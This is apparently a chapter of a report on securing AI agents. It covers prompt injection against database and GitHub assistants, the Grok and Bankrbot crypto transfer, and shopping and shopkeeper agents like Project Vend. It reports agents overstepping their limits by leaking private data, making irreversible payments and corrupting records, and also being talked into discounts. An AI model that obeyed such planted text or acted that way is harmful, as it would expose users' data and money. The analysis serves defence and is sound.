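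Supabase's server has a read-only mode, which would have blocked this way of sending data out, but not any others that the developer had given the agent. According to Willison, any tool that can load an image from the web or show the user a link to click could be used to send data out.

Supabase listed Willison's three capabilities correctly but then restated them "in technical terms" as a model that interprets language, autonomous tool calls and access to private data. Nearly every useful agent fits that description. The restatement omits exposure to text from outsiders and the ability to send data out, which are often the easiest to change.

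### A read-only connection that could write

In 2026 researchers at the security company Trend Micro tested a similar arrangement. TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II* describes a simulated support service whose agent read customers' tickets and answered them in comments. The agent's service account could also read a table of access tokens, which customers could not. A ticket led the agent to read the tokens and post them as a comment, even though its MCP server was advertised as read-only.

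The server ran each query in a read-only mode, but a coding flaw let a query leave that mode. Anthropic wrote the original server as a reference example and deprecated it in July 2025. Datadog Security Labs disclosed the flaw in August 2025, but a packaged copy with more than 100,000 downloads was still on Docker Hub, a public library of ready-to-run software, until early 2026. TrendAI reported the copy to Docker on 28 January. Docker confirmed the finding two days later and later removed the copy.

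TrendAI concludes that neither the injection nor the flaw would have been enough alone. This is true of the connection it tested, where the agent could write the comment only because of the flaw. But the agent's job was to answer tickets, so a real version of this service would need an approved way to post comments, and the tokens could have leaked that way too. General Analysis's demonstration required no coding flaw. The flaw defeated one safeguard, but giving the agent access to the tokens was dangerous even without the flaw.

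The safeguard also belonged in the database rather than in the server's code. The agent's write succeeded, so the database account the server used must have had permission to change data, and only the server's code restricted it. In Supabase's read-only mode, the server runs queries as a database user with read-only rights, so the database rejects any write, whatever query the model produces.

TrendAI also built a passport-checking system like those banks use. Customers could upload a passport and review the details the agent extracted, while the agent could read and change every customer's record. Text hidden in a passport image led the agent to copy other people's details into the uploader's record, and the review page displayed them. The researchers tried 200 such texts on each of 13 models. Most major vendors had at least one model that leaked something at least once. This shows that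 the weakness is widespread, but not how often a given model would fail.

### Damage without a leak

Another of TrendAI's agents was meant only to assign a priority to each new ticket. It ran unsupervised on a schedule, and its database account could change customer records as well as tickets. A ticket led it to encrypt every customer's email address with a passphrase the outsider knew. Logins, password resets and automatic emails would then fail until the company recovered the passphrase or restored the addresses.

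The researchers got the same result with six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. This is good evidence that the account had far too many rights, since the agent only had to read tickets and fill in one field, like ServiceNow's ticket-sorting agent. The newest of the six models dates from 2025, so the result is weak evidence about how current models would respond.

No private data left the company, so the trifecta does not cover this case. Blocking every route for data to leave would not have protected the email addresses. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) acknowledged that the trifecta "only covers the risk of data exfiltration" and welcomed Meta's "Rule of Two", which also covers an agent's ability to change things. In an online discussion of the piece, he added that untrusted input combined with the ability to change things can cause harm even when the agent has no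 access to sensitive data.

The test can miss financial harm in the same way. Suppose the shop's agent can issue a refund for an order number but cannot read any customer's details. If a courier's note leads it to refund the $80 kettle, the shop loses the money even though the agent had no private data to reveal.

| Demonstration | Outsider's text | Excess right | Harm | All three parts of the trifecta? |
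|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's database assistant | Support ticket | Reading the tokens | Tokens leak into the ticket | Yes |
| Support agent with a "read-only" connection | Support ticket | Reading the tokens | Tokens leak into a comment | Yes |
| Passport checker | Passport image | Reading other customers' records | Details leak onto the review page | Yes |
| Ticket-sorting agent | Support ticket | Changing customer records | The company loses the use of its customers' email addresses | Not needed |

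### A public issue and private repositories

Developers mix public text and private data in much the same way on GitHub. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository, but only people with permission can open a private repository. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), by Invariant Labs, demonstrates a risk of letting an assistant work with both. Invariant Labs connected Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop assistant, to a GitHub account through GitHub's official MCP server. The account's owner asked the assistant to look at the open issues in a public repository.

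One of those issues, filed by an outsider, led the assistant to read the owner's private repositories and publish some of what it found in a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public repository. The published details included the owner's salary and plans to move to South America. All the repositories were set up for the demonstration.

According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the assistant could access the private information because the server works with the user's account. GitHub received only requests that the owner was entitled to make, so the attack did not exploit a bug in GitHub's software. Invariant Labs therefore argued that GitHub could not solve the problem just by changing its server.

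Invariant Labs recommends limiting the agent to one repository per session, a rule that its own product can enforce. This works well on GitHub because each repository is either public or private, so an agent that has read a public issue could not then open a private repository. The rule would also block legitimate work that spans two repositories. Supabase has a similar setting that limits the agent to one project, but it would not have stopped the leak to the customer. The tickets and the tokens were in the same database, so the developer needed separate access rights for each table.

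In August 2025, GitHub (2025) began scanning tool calls that involve public repositories for secrets such as access tokens, citing prompt injection as one reason. The scanning could catch a leaked token like those in the Supabase demonstration, but it would probably miss the salary and the plans to move, because neither is a credential.

### What a user agrees to

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of another assistant, a commercial product that reads GitHub issues. The researchers, who work at IBM, tested an isolated copy in 2025. A repository's owner starts the assistant by tagging an issue. The assistant then reads the issue and its comments, examines the code and proposes a fix.

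The researchers found that an outsider who could only view the code and file issues could corrupt the proposed repairs. An outsider could also run commands on the system that hosted the assistant, which had access to copies of other customers' repositories.

The product's developers told Eykholt and colleagues that an owner who tags an issue is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". Eykholt and colleagues reject this because an outsider can hide text that the assistant reads but the owner does not see. The developers' argument would be weak even if all the text were visible, because an owner who asks for a bug to be repaired has agreed to a repair, and cannot consent to the disclosure of somebody else's code. Similarly, the developer who asked for a list of tickets had authorized the agent to read them, but not to do whatever their authors wanted.

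### Whose configuration was at fault

Supabase also put much of the blame on the customer's setup. In September 2025 it wrote that no customer had reported a data leak through MCP, and that a security team would never have approved the demonstrated configuration. Its main advice was never to connect an agent to production data, the live data of a working application. Supabase's documentation page *Model context protocol (MCP)* advises developers who must use real data to choose read-only mode. When Willison wrote about the demonstration in July 2025, he acknowledged that the documentation already recommended this setting, but he wanted much more explicit warnings about injection.

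The advice about production data is sound, because an outsider gains nothing from a database of invented customers. However, such a database does not contain the latest real tickets, so a developer who follows the advice cannot have her assistant list them. Supabase also conceded that many of its users build applications alone, with no security team, and work directly on live databases. A company that knows this is responsible for choosing safe defaults.

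Supabase has partly addressed the problem. When it replied to General Analysis, it did not host an MCP server, so developers ran the software themselves or relied on another company to run it. By July 2026 it hosted one, and its dashboard generated a connection address that limited the agent to reading data in one project. But a developer who used the plain address, which appeared in the basic example on the software's page, gave the agent write access to every project in her organisation. A safer design would make the plain address read-only and require developers to request any further access.

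The company had also tried to stop the model from following the instructions. It put warnings around query results, tested whether the attack still worked on weaker models, and experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous content. It concluded that these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it, so it also told developers to keep approving each tool call by hand, while warning that they would tire of doing so.

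*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) reports a study Anthropic published on how well such approval works in its programming agent. Partway through a session, each of 1,053 paid testers received a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused. Claude Code's auto mode, which screens actions automatically, would have blocked 89% of the commands. Claude Desktop also asks for confirmation by default, but Invariant Labs observed that many people select "Always Allow" and stop checking.

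Current models also resist injection much better than those in the 2025 demonstrations. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 scenarios against Claude Code in auto mode, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reports that later that August the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack that he said worked 80% of the time. The two results are compatible, because Trajectory Labs used a fixed set of scenarios and Rehberger could look for a new attack.

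In response to Anthropic's figures, Willison resolved to find a practical way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. For the developer who wanted to see the latest tickets, the support worker's role already provided that level of access.

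## Agents that can send money

On 4 May 2026, a bot called Bankrbot sent a stranger about $150,000 in cryptocurrency because another company's chatbot had posted a message requesting the transfer. Unlike the Supabase and GitHub leaks, which were demonstrations with planted data, this incident involved real tokens. Nobody can cancel a completed cryptocurrency transfer, so recovering the money depended on finding the recipient and pressuring him.

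### An order written by another chatbot

Bankrbot carries out cryptocurrency transactions when people ask it to in ordinary language, including in public posts on the social network X. Grok, xAI's chatbot, also answers posts on X. Bankr, the company behind Bankrbot, creates a wallet (an account that holds cryptocurrency) for every X account that interacts with its bot, so Grok's account had one too, though nobody at xAI administered it. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* quotes Bankr's explanation that whoever controls the X account controls the wallet.

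The outsider wrote a post to Grok. Grok's public reply contained a request to Bankrbot to send 3 billion DRB, a thinly traded token, to the outsider's wallet, and Bankrbot sent them. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* puts their value at the time at $155,000 to $200,000.

Each bot relied on an assumption that is usually reasonable. Grok treated the stranger's post as a request for a reply, which is harmless as long as people only read the reply. Bankrbot treated a post from Grok's account as an order from the wallet's owner. That is tolerable for most accounts, because the owner writes the posts, but the content of Grok's posts depends on what strangers ask it. By accepting those posts as orders, Bankr had in effect given Grok a payment tool.

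The post came from Grok's account, and that account was allowed to spend the tokens, so Bankr's authentication and authorization checks both worked as designed. The mistake was in deciding whose words counted as a request, as in De Ceukelaire's test, where the email was authentic but the customer had not decided to send it.

According to BeInCrypto, the outsider had given the wallet a Bankr Club membership token, which switched on the full set of transfer tools. MEXC's *X user tricks Grok and Bankrbot* (2026), a reposted news story, agrees that the wallet could do little without the token. CryptoSlate reports only that the outsider found the token in the wallet beforehand, which leaves open who put it there.

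If BeInCrypto is right, the outsider supplied the permission he then used. Anyone can send a token to a wallet without the owner's consent, so a membership token in a wallet does not show that the owner wants it to make payments. Meta's recovery tool had a similar flaw because it accepted an address the requester supplied. Bankr now treats the original membership tokens as collectibles that grant no membership.

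Bankr had known about the danger for at least a year. ForkLog reported that in 2025 its developer, who uses the name 0xDeployer, announced that the bot would no longer respond to Grok, which "was not designed for responsibly managing its own wallet". After the theft, 0xDeployer said that an earlier version of the bot had contained this block but that Bankr had not carried it over when it rewrote the software. Such an omission is easy to miss because the new version still does everything its users want. Bankr would have noticed it if it had kept an automated test that sent the bot an order from Grok's account and checked that the bot refused.

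Accounts differ on how much money was returned. 0xDeployer said that 80% was, and that Bankr would discuss the rest with holders of DRB tokens. Some reports described the missing 20% as an informal reward for finding a bug. The DRB Task Force, a group of token holders, called the case theft and said the outsider had offered the 80% only after the community obtained his personal details. According to the story MEXC reposted, all the money was returned after being converted into other currencies. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* records only that linked funds were "later returned or converted". Bankr's figure is the most credible, since the company would have preferred to announce a full recovery.

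### A larger transfer by mistake

People had tried to persuade agents to send them money before. In the Freysa contest of November 2024, players paid to send messages to an agent instructed never to release its prize fund, until one of them persuaded it to. In February 2026, however, a stranger asked an agent for only a small gift, and the agent gave away more than Bankrbot did.

Nik Pash, an engineer at OpenAI, set up a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde with $50,000 in SOL, a widely traded cryptocurrency. The bot was supposed to turn this into $1 million, according to HODL FM. Strangers then created a token named after the bot and gave the bot 5% of the supply. The bot chatted with people on X and sometimes sent them small tips. One user wrote that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL, worth $300 to $320, for treatment. SolanaFloor reports that the bot tried to send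 about that much in its own token but sent its entire holding, some 53 million tokens.

Estimates of the loss range from about $250,000 (ForkLog) to $441,000 (SolanaFloor) and about $450,000 "on paper" (Noelle, 2026, *The $450,000 Lesson No One Asked For*). *AI bot's tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile* reports that the recipient made only about $40,000 by selling the tokens, which is plausible because selling 5% of a small token's supply drives down its price. The same article mentions speculation on X that the episode was a publicity stunt, since the token's price rose by 32%.

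If the transfer was genuine, it seems to have been an error. The bot announced that it had meant to send a few dollars. Observers cited by COIN360 thought it had mixed up the units of the amount. Blockchains record tokens in very small units, much as a bank might store $3.20 as 320 cents, so such a mistake can send far too much. This is only a guess, and a misplaced decimal point would be unlikely to produce exactly the wallet's full balance.

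The user may well have invented the story, as a shop customer might to get a late refund. But it persuaded the bot only to make a small gift of the kind it often made. The message contained nothing that a prompt injection detector should have blocked, and its wording doesn't explain why a $320 tip became a six-figure transfer.

### Limits that do not depend on the cause

Bankr's help page, *Protecting Your Account*, lists two limits that would have helped in both cases. By default, a wallet can send at most $500 per transaction and $500 in any 24 hours. The owner can also restrict transfers to a list of approved recipients, but this is off by default. The page is undated, so it is unclear whether Bankr introduced the $500 limits after the theft or the limits already existed but did not apply to it.

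| | Bankrbot | Lobstar Wilde |
|---|---|---|
| Payment the wallet's owner would have accepted | None | A tip of about $320 |
| Value sent | $155,000 to $200,000 | $250,000 to $450,000 on paper |
| Apparent cause | An outsider's order in another bot's post | An error in the amount |
| Effect of a $500 limit | Refuses the transfer | Refuses the transfer but would allow the tip |
| Effect of a recipient list | Refuses the transfer | Refuses the transfer and would also block the tip |

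Both limits are fixed checks on the payment itself, so they work whether an attacker or a mistake caused it. The recipient list is stricter, but it would be useless for a bot whose purpose includes tipping strangers. A spending limit suits such a bot better, but it allows small losses to continue, so the owner still needs to review the payments from time to time. Someone who could take $500 every day would have $182,500 after a year, about as much as left Grok's wallet in one transfer.

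The code must also calculate the value from the transaction it is about to send. If Lobstar Wilde's software had compared the limit with the model's mistaken estimate of the amount, the software would have approved the transfer as a $320 tip. For a thinly traded token, the code also needs either a reliable price or a limit on the number of tokens.

After the theft, Bankr restored a stricter block on Grok and pointed users to several optional protections. One restricts which computers may use a program's access key, which would not have helped because the order arrived as a post on X. Another stops the bot from acting on replies on X. It would have prevented the transfer, but someone has to switch it on, and nobody at xAI was managing the wallet. Protections like this therefore have to be on by default for wallets that a company creates automatically.

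Other companies sell similar controls. Circle's *How-to* on spending policies describes spending limits over a rolling period and lists of permitted or blocked addresses for its agent wallets. Researchers have measured how much a fixed check helps when people repeatedly attack a payment agent.

### Agents that shop

A shopping agent is harder to restrict than a wallet that only sends tips. Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy a kettle for up to $80. The agent has to read the websites of sellers new to both of them, then pay one. If she approves a list of sellers in advance, she has done much of the shopping herself. Even with an $80 spending limit, a fake shop could take the full $80.

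In July 2026 the security company Zscaler described two active campaigns in which websites contained hidden instructions for agents. The instructions led agents to make unauthorized payments and to trust fake sites, according to the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments*. A payment limit reduces the damage from unauthorized payments. Misplaced trust is worse for a customer who relies on the agent to judge sellers, because a seller that the agent wrongly approves will look legitimate to her too.

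Zscaler sells protection against online attacks, so it benefits when companies worry about them. The OECD's entry, which it labels as AI-generated, mentions financial losses but doesn't give the amounts or the number of victims. It is good evidence that criminals have started trying this, but weak evidence about how often they succeed.

A seller can also cheat an agent without using hidden instructions. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave 12 models a budget and 80 tasks that involved buying data from simulated sellers. Some sellers quoted more than their listed price, asked the agent to pay again for something it had already bought, or delivered the wrong item. The agents paid with a digital dollar over x402, a protocol for paying for individual web requests. The researchers compared every payment with the seller's quote and the agent's expense report.

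Nine of the 12 models fell for a trap at least once. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. On the 26 tasks designed around dishonest sellers, Astra passed all 26 and GPT-6 Luna passed two. Two kinds of trap accounted for 112 of the 141 successful ones:

- Agents accepted a price above the listed one in 60 of 343 cases.
- Agents paid again for data they already had in 52 of the 108 cases in which a seller asked them to.

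Sellers asked two models from the same company, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, for a repeat payment nine times each. Opus refused every time, while Sonnet always paid. Sonnet still passed all 27 tasks that mainly tested whether it could stay within a budget. A spending limit therefore doesn't protect a customer from a seller who charges twice if both charges fit within the limit. A list of approved recipients doesn't either, because the seller may already be on it.

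Ordinary code could stop both common traps by comparing each quote with the listed price and searching the agent's receipts for the same item before the agent pays, as Chen and colleagues recommend. These checks need exceptions. For example, a customer might want a second kettle as a present, so the code should ask her about a repeated purchase instead of automatically blocking it.

The benchmark defines failure strictly. In one published example, Opus and Sonnet had each made 12 purchases when a seller asked them to pay another $0.001 for a document they had already bought. Sonnet paid, while Opus refused and bought the document from a different seller for $0.010. Opus passed and Sonnet failed, although Sonnet spent $0.009 less. The rule makes sense as a test of honest accounting, since a seller that learns it can charge twice may try larger amounts, but a failure in this experiment does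 not mean the customer lost much money.

The same caution applies to the study's estimate that agents waste between $21.00 and $70.80 of every $100. The estimate assumes that half of the money goes on a separate set of research questions, and it counts part of the cost of running the model as waste when an answer to one of these was incomplete. Claude Fable 5.2 wasted the least, and $19.60 of its $21.00 came from shortcomings in its research answers and none from payment or budget errors.

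Chen and colleagues work for BlockRun, which runs the gateway they used to test the models. The company would benefit if more agents bought things and if customers saw a need to choose models carefully. The study used tiny budgets and ran each model once on each task, so it can't show how often agents lose money to real shops. But the contrast between nine refusals and nine payments is too large to attribute to chance.

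### What the bank sees

These researchers knew each task, quote and delivery, while a customer's bank usually sees only a login and a payment.

Suppose the customer who wants an $80 kettle gives her agent the password to her bank account, and the bank later receives an order to pay a website $240. She may have approved the higher price, the agent may have misread the price or followed hidden instructions on the website, or a thief may have stolen the password. In each case the bank can receive the same valid password and the same order. Unlike the shop's payment system, which saw only the assistant's service account, the bank sees the customer's own login and can't tell whether an agent is using it.

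Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* (Axios, 22 October) that major US banks had detected agents they had not approved inside customers' accounts. In most cases, customers had given the agents their login details, which most banks forbid. Some agents had contacted the banks' call centres. One executive said the bank struggled to tell whether a customer had authorized an agent or the agent had got into the account by itself.

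Mills's sources also said that some agents appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. Most of these sources were anonymous, and their own account weakens the claim, because a bank that can't tell which activity a customer directed can't be sure that an agent acted on its own. Morgan Stanley told Axios that it had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". The evidence that customers share passwords with agents is much stronger, and CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* also presents password sharing as the usual case.

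On 22 September, PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) reported that a group of global banks had warned about the safety risks of letting agents buy things. By late October, according to Mills, Morgan Stanley had begun to block outside agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were restricting them. Chase told customers not to give their usernames and passwords to anyone. Banks were also planning how to restore customers' access to their accounts after a serious incident.

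Mills reports that most banks already allow read-only access or are moving towards it. An agent with this access, like a budgeting app such as Quicken, can see a customer's balance and transactions but can't move money. This is a sound use of least privilege for an agent that only needs to plan a budget, though the agent could still pass private financial details to an outsider. A customer who wants the agent to make purchases may go back to sharing her password, which gives the agent every right she has.

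The bank could catch more unauthorized payments if it knew what limits the customer had set for her agent. She might confirm directly with the bank that the agent may spend up to $80 on one purchase this week. The bank would then refuse the $240 payment without working out why the agent tried to make it. It still couldn't judge whether the $80 kettle was the one she wanted. Speakers at a banking conference in November discussed how banks could verify what shoppers had delegated to software, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

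### Who reimburses whom

A spending limit works even if nobody knows why a payment was wrong, but a claim for reimbursement usually depends on the reason. The customer has a strong claim against the bank if a thief stole her password, but none if she approved the $240 payment. The law is least clear when she gave the agent access and it did something she had not asked for.

Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers from bank accounts, protects customers against unauthorized transfers. But it generally excludes transfers by someone the customer gave the means of access, unless the customer has told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Lawyers could argue about whether an agent counts as such a person, and whether a customer who allowed an $80 purchase gave access for a $240 one. PYMNTS notes that credit cards and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing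 an agent's purchase. The outcome may therefore depend on how the agent paid as well as what it did. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers expect agents to test the limits of existing consumer protection law.

Citi, PNC and Citizens now hold customers liable for what agents do with their accounts, according to *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026), a post on a consultant's blog. PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) reported similar terms at Wells Fargo on 24 November. Two weeks later, California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting these losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

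Banks have a reasonable argument when a customer breaks their rules by sharing her password with software the bank has never examined. That argument is weaker if the bank offers no safer way to let an agent pay. Customers also have difficulty judging an agent, because two models from the same company can differ as much as Opus and Sonnet did.

A New York enforcement attorney argued at the November conference that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions. Providers can improve the agents and often hold the records of what happened. A seller's liability for its own chatbot's promises is a separate matter.

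According to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms limit liability to twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Under that limit, a small business that pays $100 a month could recover at most $1,200 from the provider. If its agent sent $10,000 to the wrong supplier, the business would have to absorb the other $8,800 or recover it elsewhere.

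Hua and colleagues propose that providers put down a deposit and promise that their agents will follow certain rules, such as paying only approved merchants or staying below a fixed amount per payment. If the records show that an agent broke a rule, the customer automatically receives a preset sum. In tests on three existing benchmarks, which covered many tasks besides payments, the system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. This rose to 79.8% when the researchers changed some of the agents' software to record more information, including users' permissions, in a form that code could read. The system raised a false alarm in about 7% of the runs without a violation.

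Many of the errors arose because the customer's wishes were stated only in prose. In one test, a user asked an agent to email hotel details to his wife and gave her address in the request. The system reported a violation because the address was not on its list of approved recipients. A bank would have the same trouble with an instruction to buy "a good kettle". The proposal also gives customers a reason to provoke violations deliberately. Hua and colleagues would pay these customers anyway, because they hold that an agent should follow its rules even when its user tries to make it break them.

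## Shopkeeper agents talked into discounts, and who bears the loss

Companies also let agents sell things. A customer may be able to exploit a selling agent just by asking for a lower price, without using a false identity or hidden text. In 2025, Anthropic tried out a selling agent on its own staff by putting one of its models in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office.

### The lunchroom shop

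Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, set up a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, named Claudius, decided what to stock and how much to charge. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices at the checkout and talk to customers on Slack. It could also email Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the fridge and played the part of the wholesaler. The system prompt told the agent to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

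Anthropic's employees soon talked Claudius into giving out many discount codes. It also lowered prices it had already quoted and gave some items away, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. Tungsten cubes had become a craze after one employee jokingly asked for one, and Claudius quoted prices for them without researching what they cost. The shop's steepest loss came when Claudius bought many metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid.

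Claudius also offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount. When one employee questioned this because employees made up 99% of its customers, Claudius called that an excellent point and announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Since nearly every customer qualified, the discount was in effect a price cut. If a drink costs the shop $2 and sells for $2.40, a 25% discount lowers the price to $1.80, and the shop loses 20 cents on each sale.

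Some of the poor results had causes other than persuasion. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time, it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. Customers could not talk it into everything, however. It refused orders for sensitive items and requests for help making harmful substances.

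### The missing rule

Nobody crossed a trust boundary to get these discounts. Employees were allowed to ask for them on Slack, and Claudius was allowed to grant them because Anthropic had given it control of the prices. By contrast, the kettle buyer who wrote on day 45 faced a 30-day limit in the system prompt, and the customers of Tenable's travel agent had no right to a $0 booking. Claudius had the goal of making a profit but apparently no rule on when it could give a discount or how large it could be.

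A goal of making a profit is hard to apply to a single sale. Giving one customer 20% off might be good for business, and one free bag of chips costs a shop little. The agent had to weigh a specific request against an effect on profit that would appear only over many sales. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it far too willing to agree to customers' requests.

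The shop's owner could have supplied the rule, for example by barring the agent from selling below cost, taking more than 20% off, or giving more than $50 in discounts in a week. Ordinary code can check all three limits before a price changes, and the agent can still haggle within them. The weekly limit is necessary because the other two don't cap the number of discounts. But a shop that has bought too many metal cubes may have to sell them at a loss, so a person would need a way to approve a clearance sale.

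### A clerk with the same discretion

Customers talk human clerks into discounts too, and shops still give clerks some discretion because an occasional exception keeps people coming back. A clerk usually knows roughly how far she can go, even without a written rule, and would expect to lose her job if she gave away the stock.

A human clerk notices when the same person keeps asking for a discount, and the customer would probably be too embarrassed to try a fifth time. If an agent treats each conversation as new and grants 5% of requests for an undeserved discount, someone who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one. Anthropic's shopkeeper agent, Claudius, had notes it could consult because the shop's full history would not fit in its context, but Anthropic still found that learning and memory were substantial challenges.

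More memory can also make an agent's decisions worse. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents misled by their stored memories, includes an agent that remembers giving full refunds for lost parcels and then gives them to customers who signed for their parcels. Another reads on a forum that people who return a lot of goods are cheats, and starts refusing such customers automatically. A shop that lets its agent remember past exceptions should therefore record the reason for each one.

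Forged documents can also fool an agent. A clerk who doubts a doctor's note can inspect the paper or phone the surgery, but an agent may have only an uploaded image and no tool for checking it, so a forged note can work as well as a real one. Claudius even accepted claims made without evidence. During a staff vote on a name for its new manager, which was also an agent, it believed an employee who claimed that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name. After a further suggestion, it announced that a member of staff had been elected chief executive.

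### A manager for the shopkeeper

That manager was part of the second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025 under the same title, *Project Vend* (2025). In this phase, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. It had software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and a way to collect payment before ordering. Its inventory system always showed what each item had cost. Anthropic opened more shops in New York and London, and weekly losses became rare.

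The manager, Seymour Cash, set sales targets and approved or denied Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently. In one message it said that all financial decisions needed its approval and that nothing should sell at a margin below 50%. It denied more than 100 of the requests for leniency but approved about eight times as many.

After the manager arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Suppose a snack costs the shop $2 and sells for $3. With 20% off, the shop still makes 40 cents. If it refunds the full price and the customer keeps the snack, it loses $2. Anthropic did not publish the number of refunds, so it is unclear how much of the saving the refunds cancelled, but the company thinks the shop may have become profitable in spite of its manager. A limit on discounts alone would have the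 same weakness, so the code has to add up everything a customer receives, whether the agent calls it a discount, a refund, a credit or a gift.

Anthropic attributes part of the problem to Claudius and Seymour Cash being the same underlying model and sharing many blind spots. An employee proposed fixing the price of a large quantity of onions months in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

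Procedures helped more. Anthropic prompted Claudius to research the price and delivery time of a new product before quoting them, which raised its prices and made its promises more realistic. Better prompts also reduced unwise discounts, though Anthropic acknowledges that customers had begun to tire of pressing for deals. The model, the tools, the prompts and the customers' behaviour all changed during the same months, so the results can't show how much the better model contributed.

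### Customers who had not tired of it

Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters try the first and second setups in their newsroom. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*, the trial lasted three weeks. Claudius started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per purchase on its own. The reporters persuaded it to give away its entire inventory. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) adds that the gifts included a PlayStation 5 and a live fish.

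The $80 limit applied to what the agent spent. There seems to have been no similar limit on what it charged, so a price of $0 would have passed. The PlayStation costs several times $80, so either a person approved that purchase or the limit was looser than it sounds.

The trial mainly tested two setups that Anthropic had built around Sonnet models, although Wilkins, in *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*, presents it as a test of the company's most advanced model. Neither setup had special defences against manipulation. The trial is still good evidence against relying on the improvements of the second phase, because they appeared among customers who were losing interest in the game.

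Andon Labs has since moved on to larger businesses. Ryan's *Will AI Store Managers Be Better Than Human Ones?* describes Andon Market, a San Francisco store that Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, set up with a $100,000 budget. Luna sets the prices and hires the staff, while human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). By September the store had few customers and was losing money fast, if the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) is right. With so few customers, this looks like ordinary commercial failure rather than the result of shoppers talking the agent into discounts. The same seems true of the errors at the company's café in Stockholm, where the agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, according to Willison's *Our AI started a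 cafe in Stockholm* (2026).

In August, Luna dismissed an Andon Market employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of a policy it had written itself (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). An agent could similarly stop applying a discount limit that exists only in its notes.

### Newer models under pressure

*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) later tested stronger models as retail agents in a simulated shop. Another model played a customer who had a plausible story and changed approach whenever the agent resisted. Unlike Claudius, these agents had a written policy that explicitly forbade what the customer wanted.

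Claude Opus 4.8 failed in 28% of the conversations and GPT-5.6 Sol in 36%. The average for six models was 39%. These figures overstate how often a real shop would have lost money. In many tasks the customer eventually gave up on her original request and asked for something the policy allowed, and an agent that did not provide it was also counted as failing.

The average rose to 56% when the customer first completed an unrelated, proper request in the same conversation. Resending the full policy to two of the models before the improper request did not help. A shop can't assume that an agent is less susceptible than a human clerk, who may also relax after a pleasant exchange with a customer.

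Hashemi Rad and colleagues also tested two kinds of supervision. In one, a second model read the policy and the conversation and could block the agent's tool calls. This lowered the average failure rate from 39% to 30%. In the other, ordinary code checked each call against rules derived from the policy, which lowered the rate to 31%. The code could miss violations that were evident only in the conversation, and neither kind of supervision could make an agent complete the permitted request. But the code interfered less with ordinary service. A score combining refusals of improper requests with success on similar proper ones rose by 8.6 points with the code and 2.0 with the supervising model.

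Some of the more capable models released since then never fell for a dishonest seller in the benchmark of shopping agents, so they may also do better as shopkeepers. But newer models are not always harder to persuade. Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, sent five models messages from customers seeking concessions they were not entitled to. After adjustment for the type of business and the model that scored the replies, GPT-5 gave in 22.5% of the time and the older GPT-4o 8.5%. Zhang scored only the first reply, and the models had no tools, so no money could have moved. Airline support was the most vulnerable of the ten types of business, with about 56% of attempts succeeding.

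### Moffatt v. Air Canada

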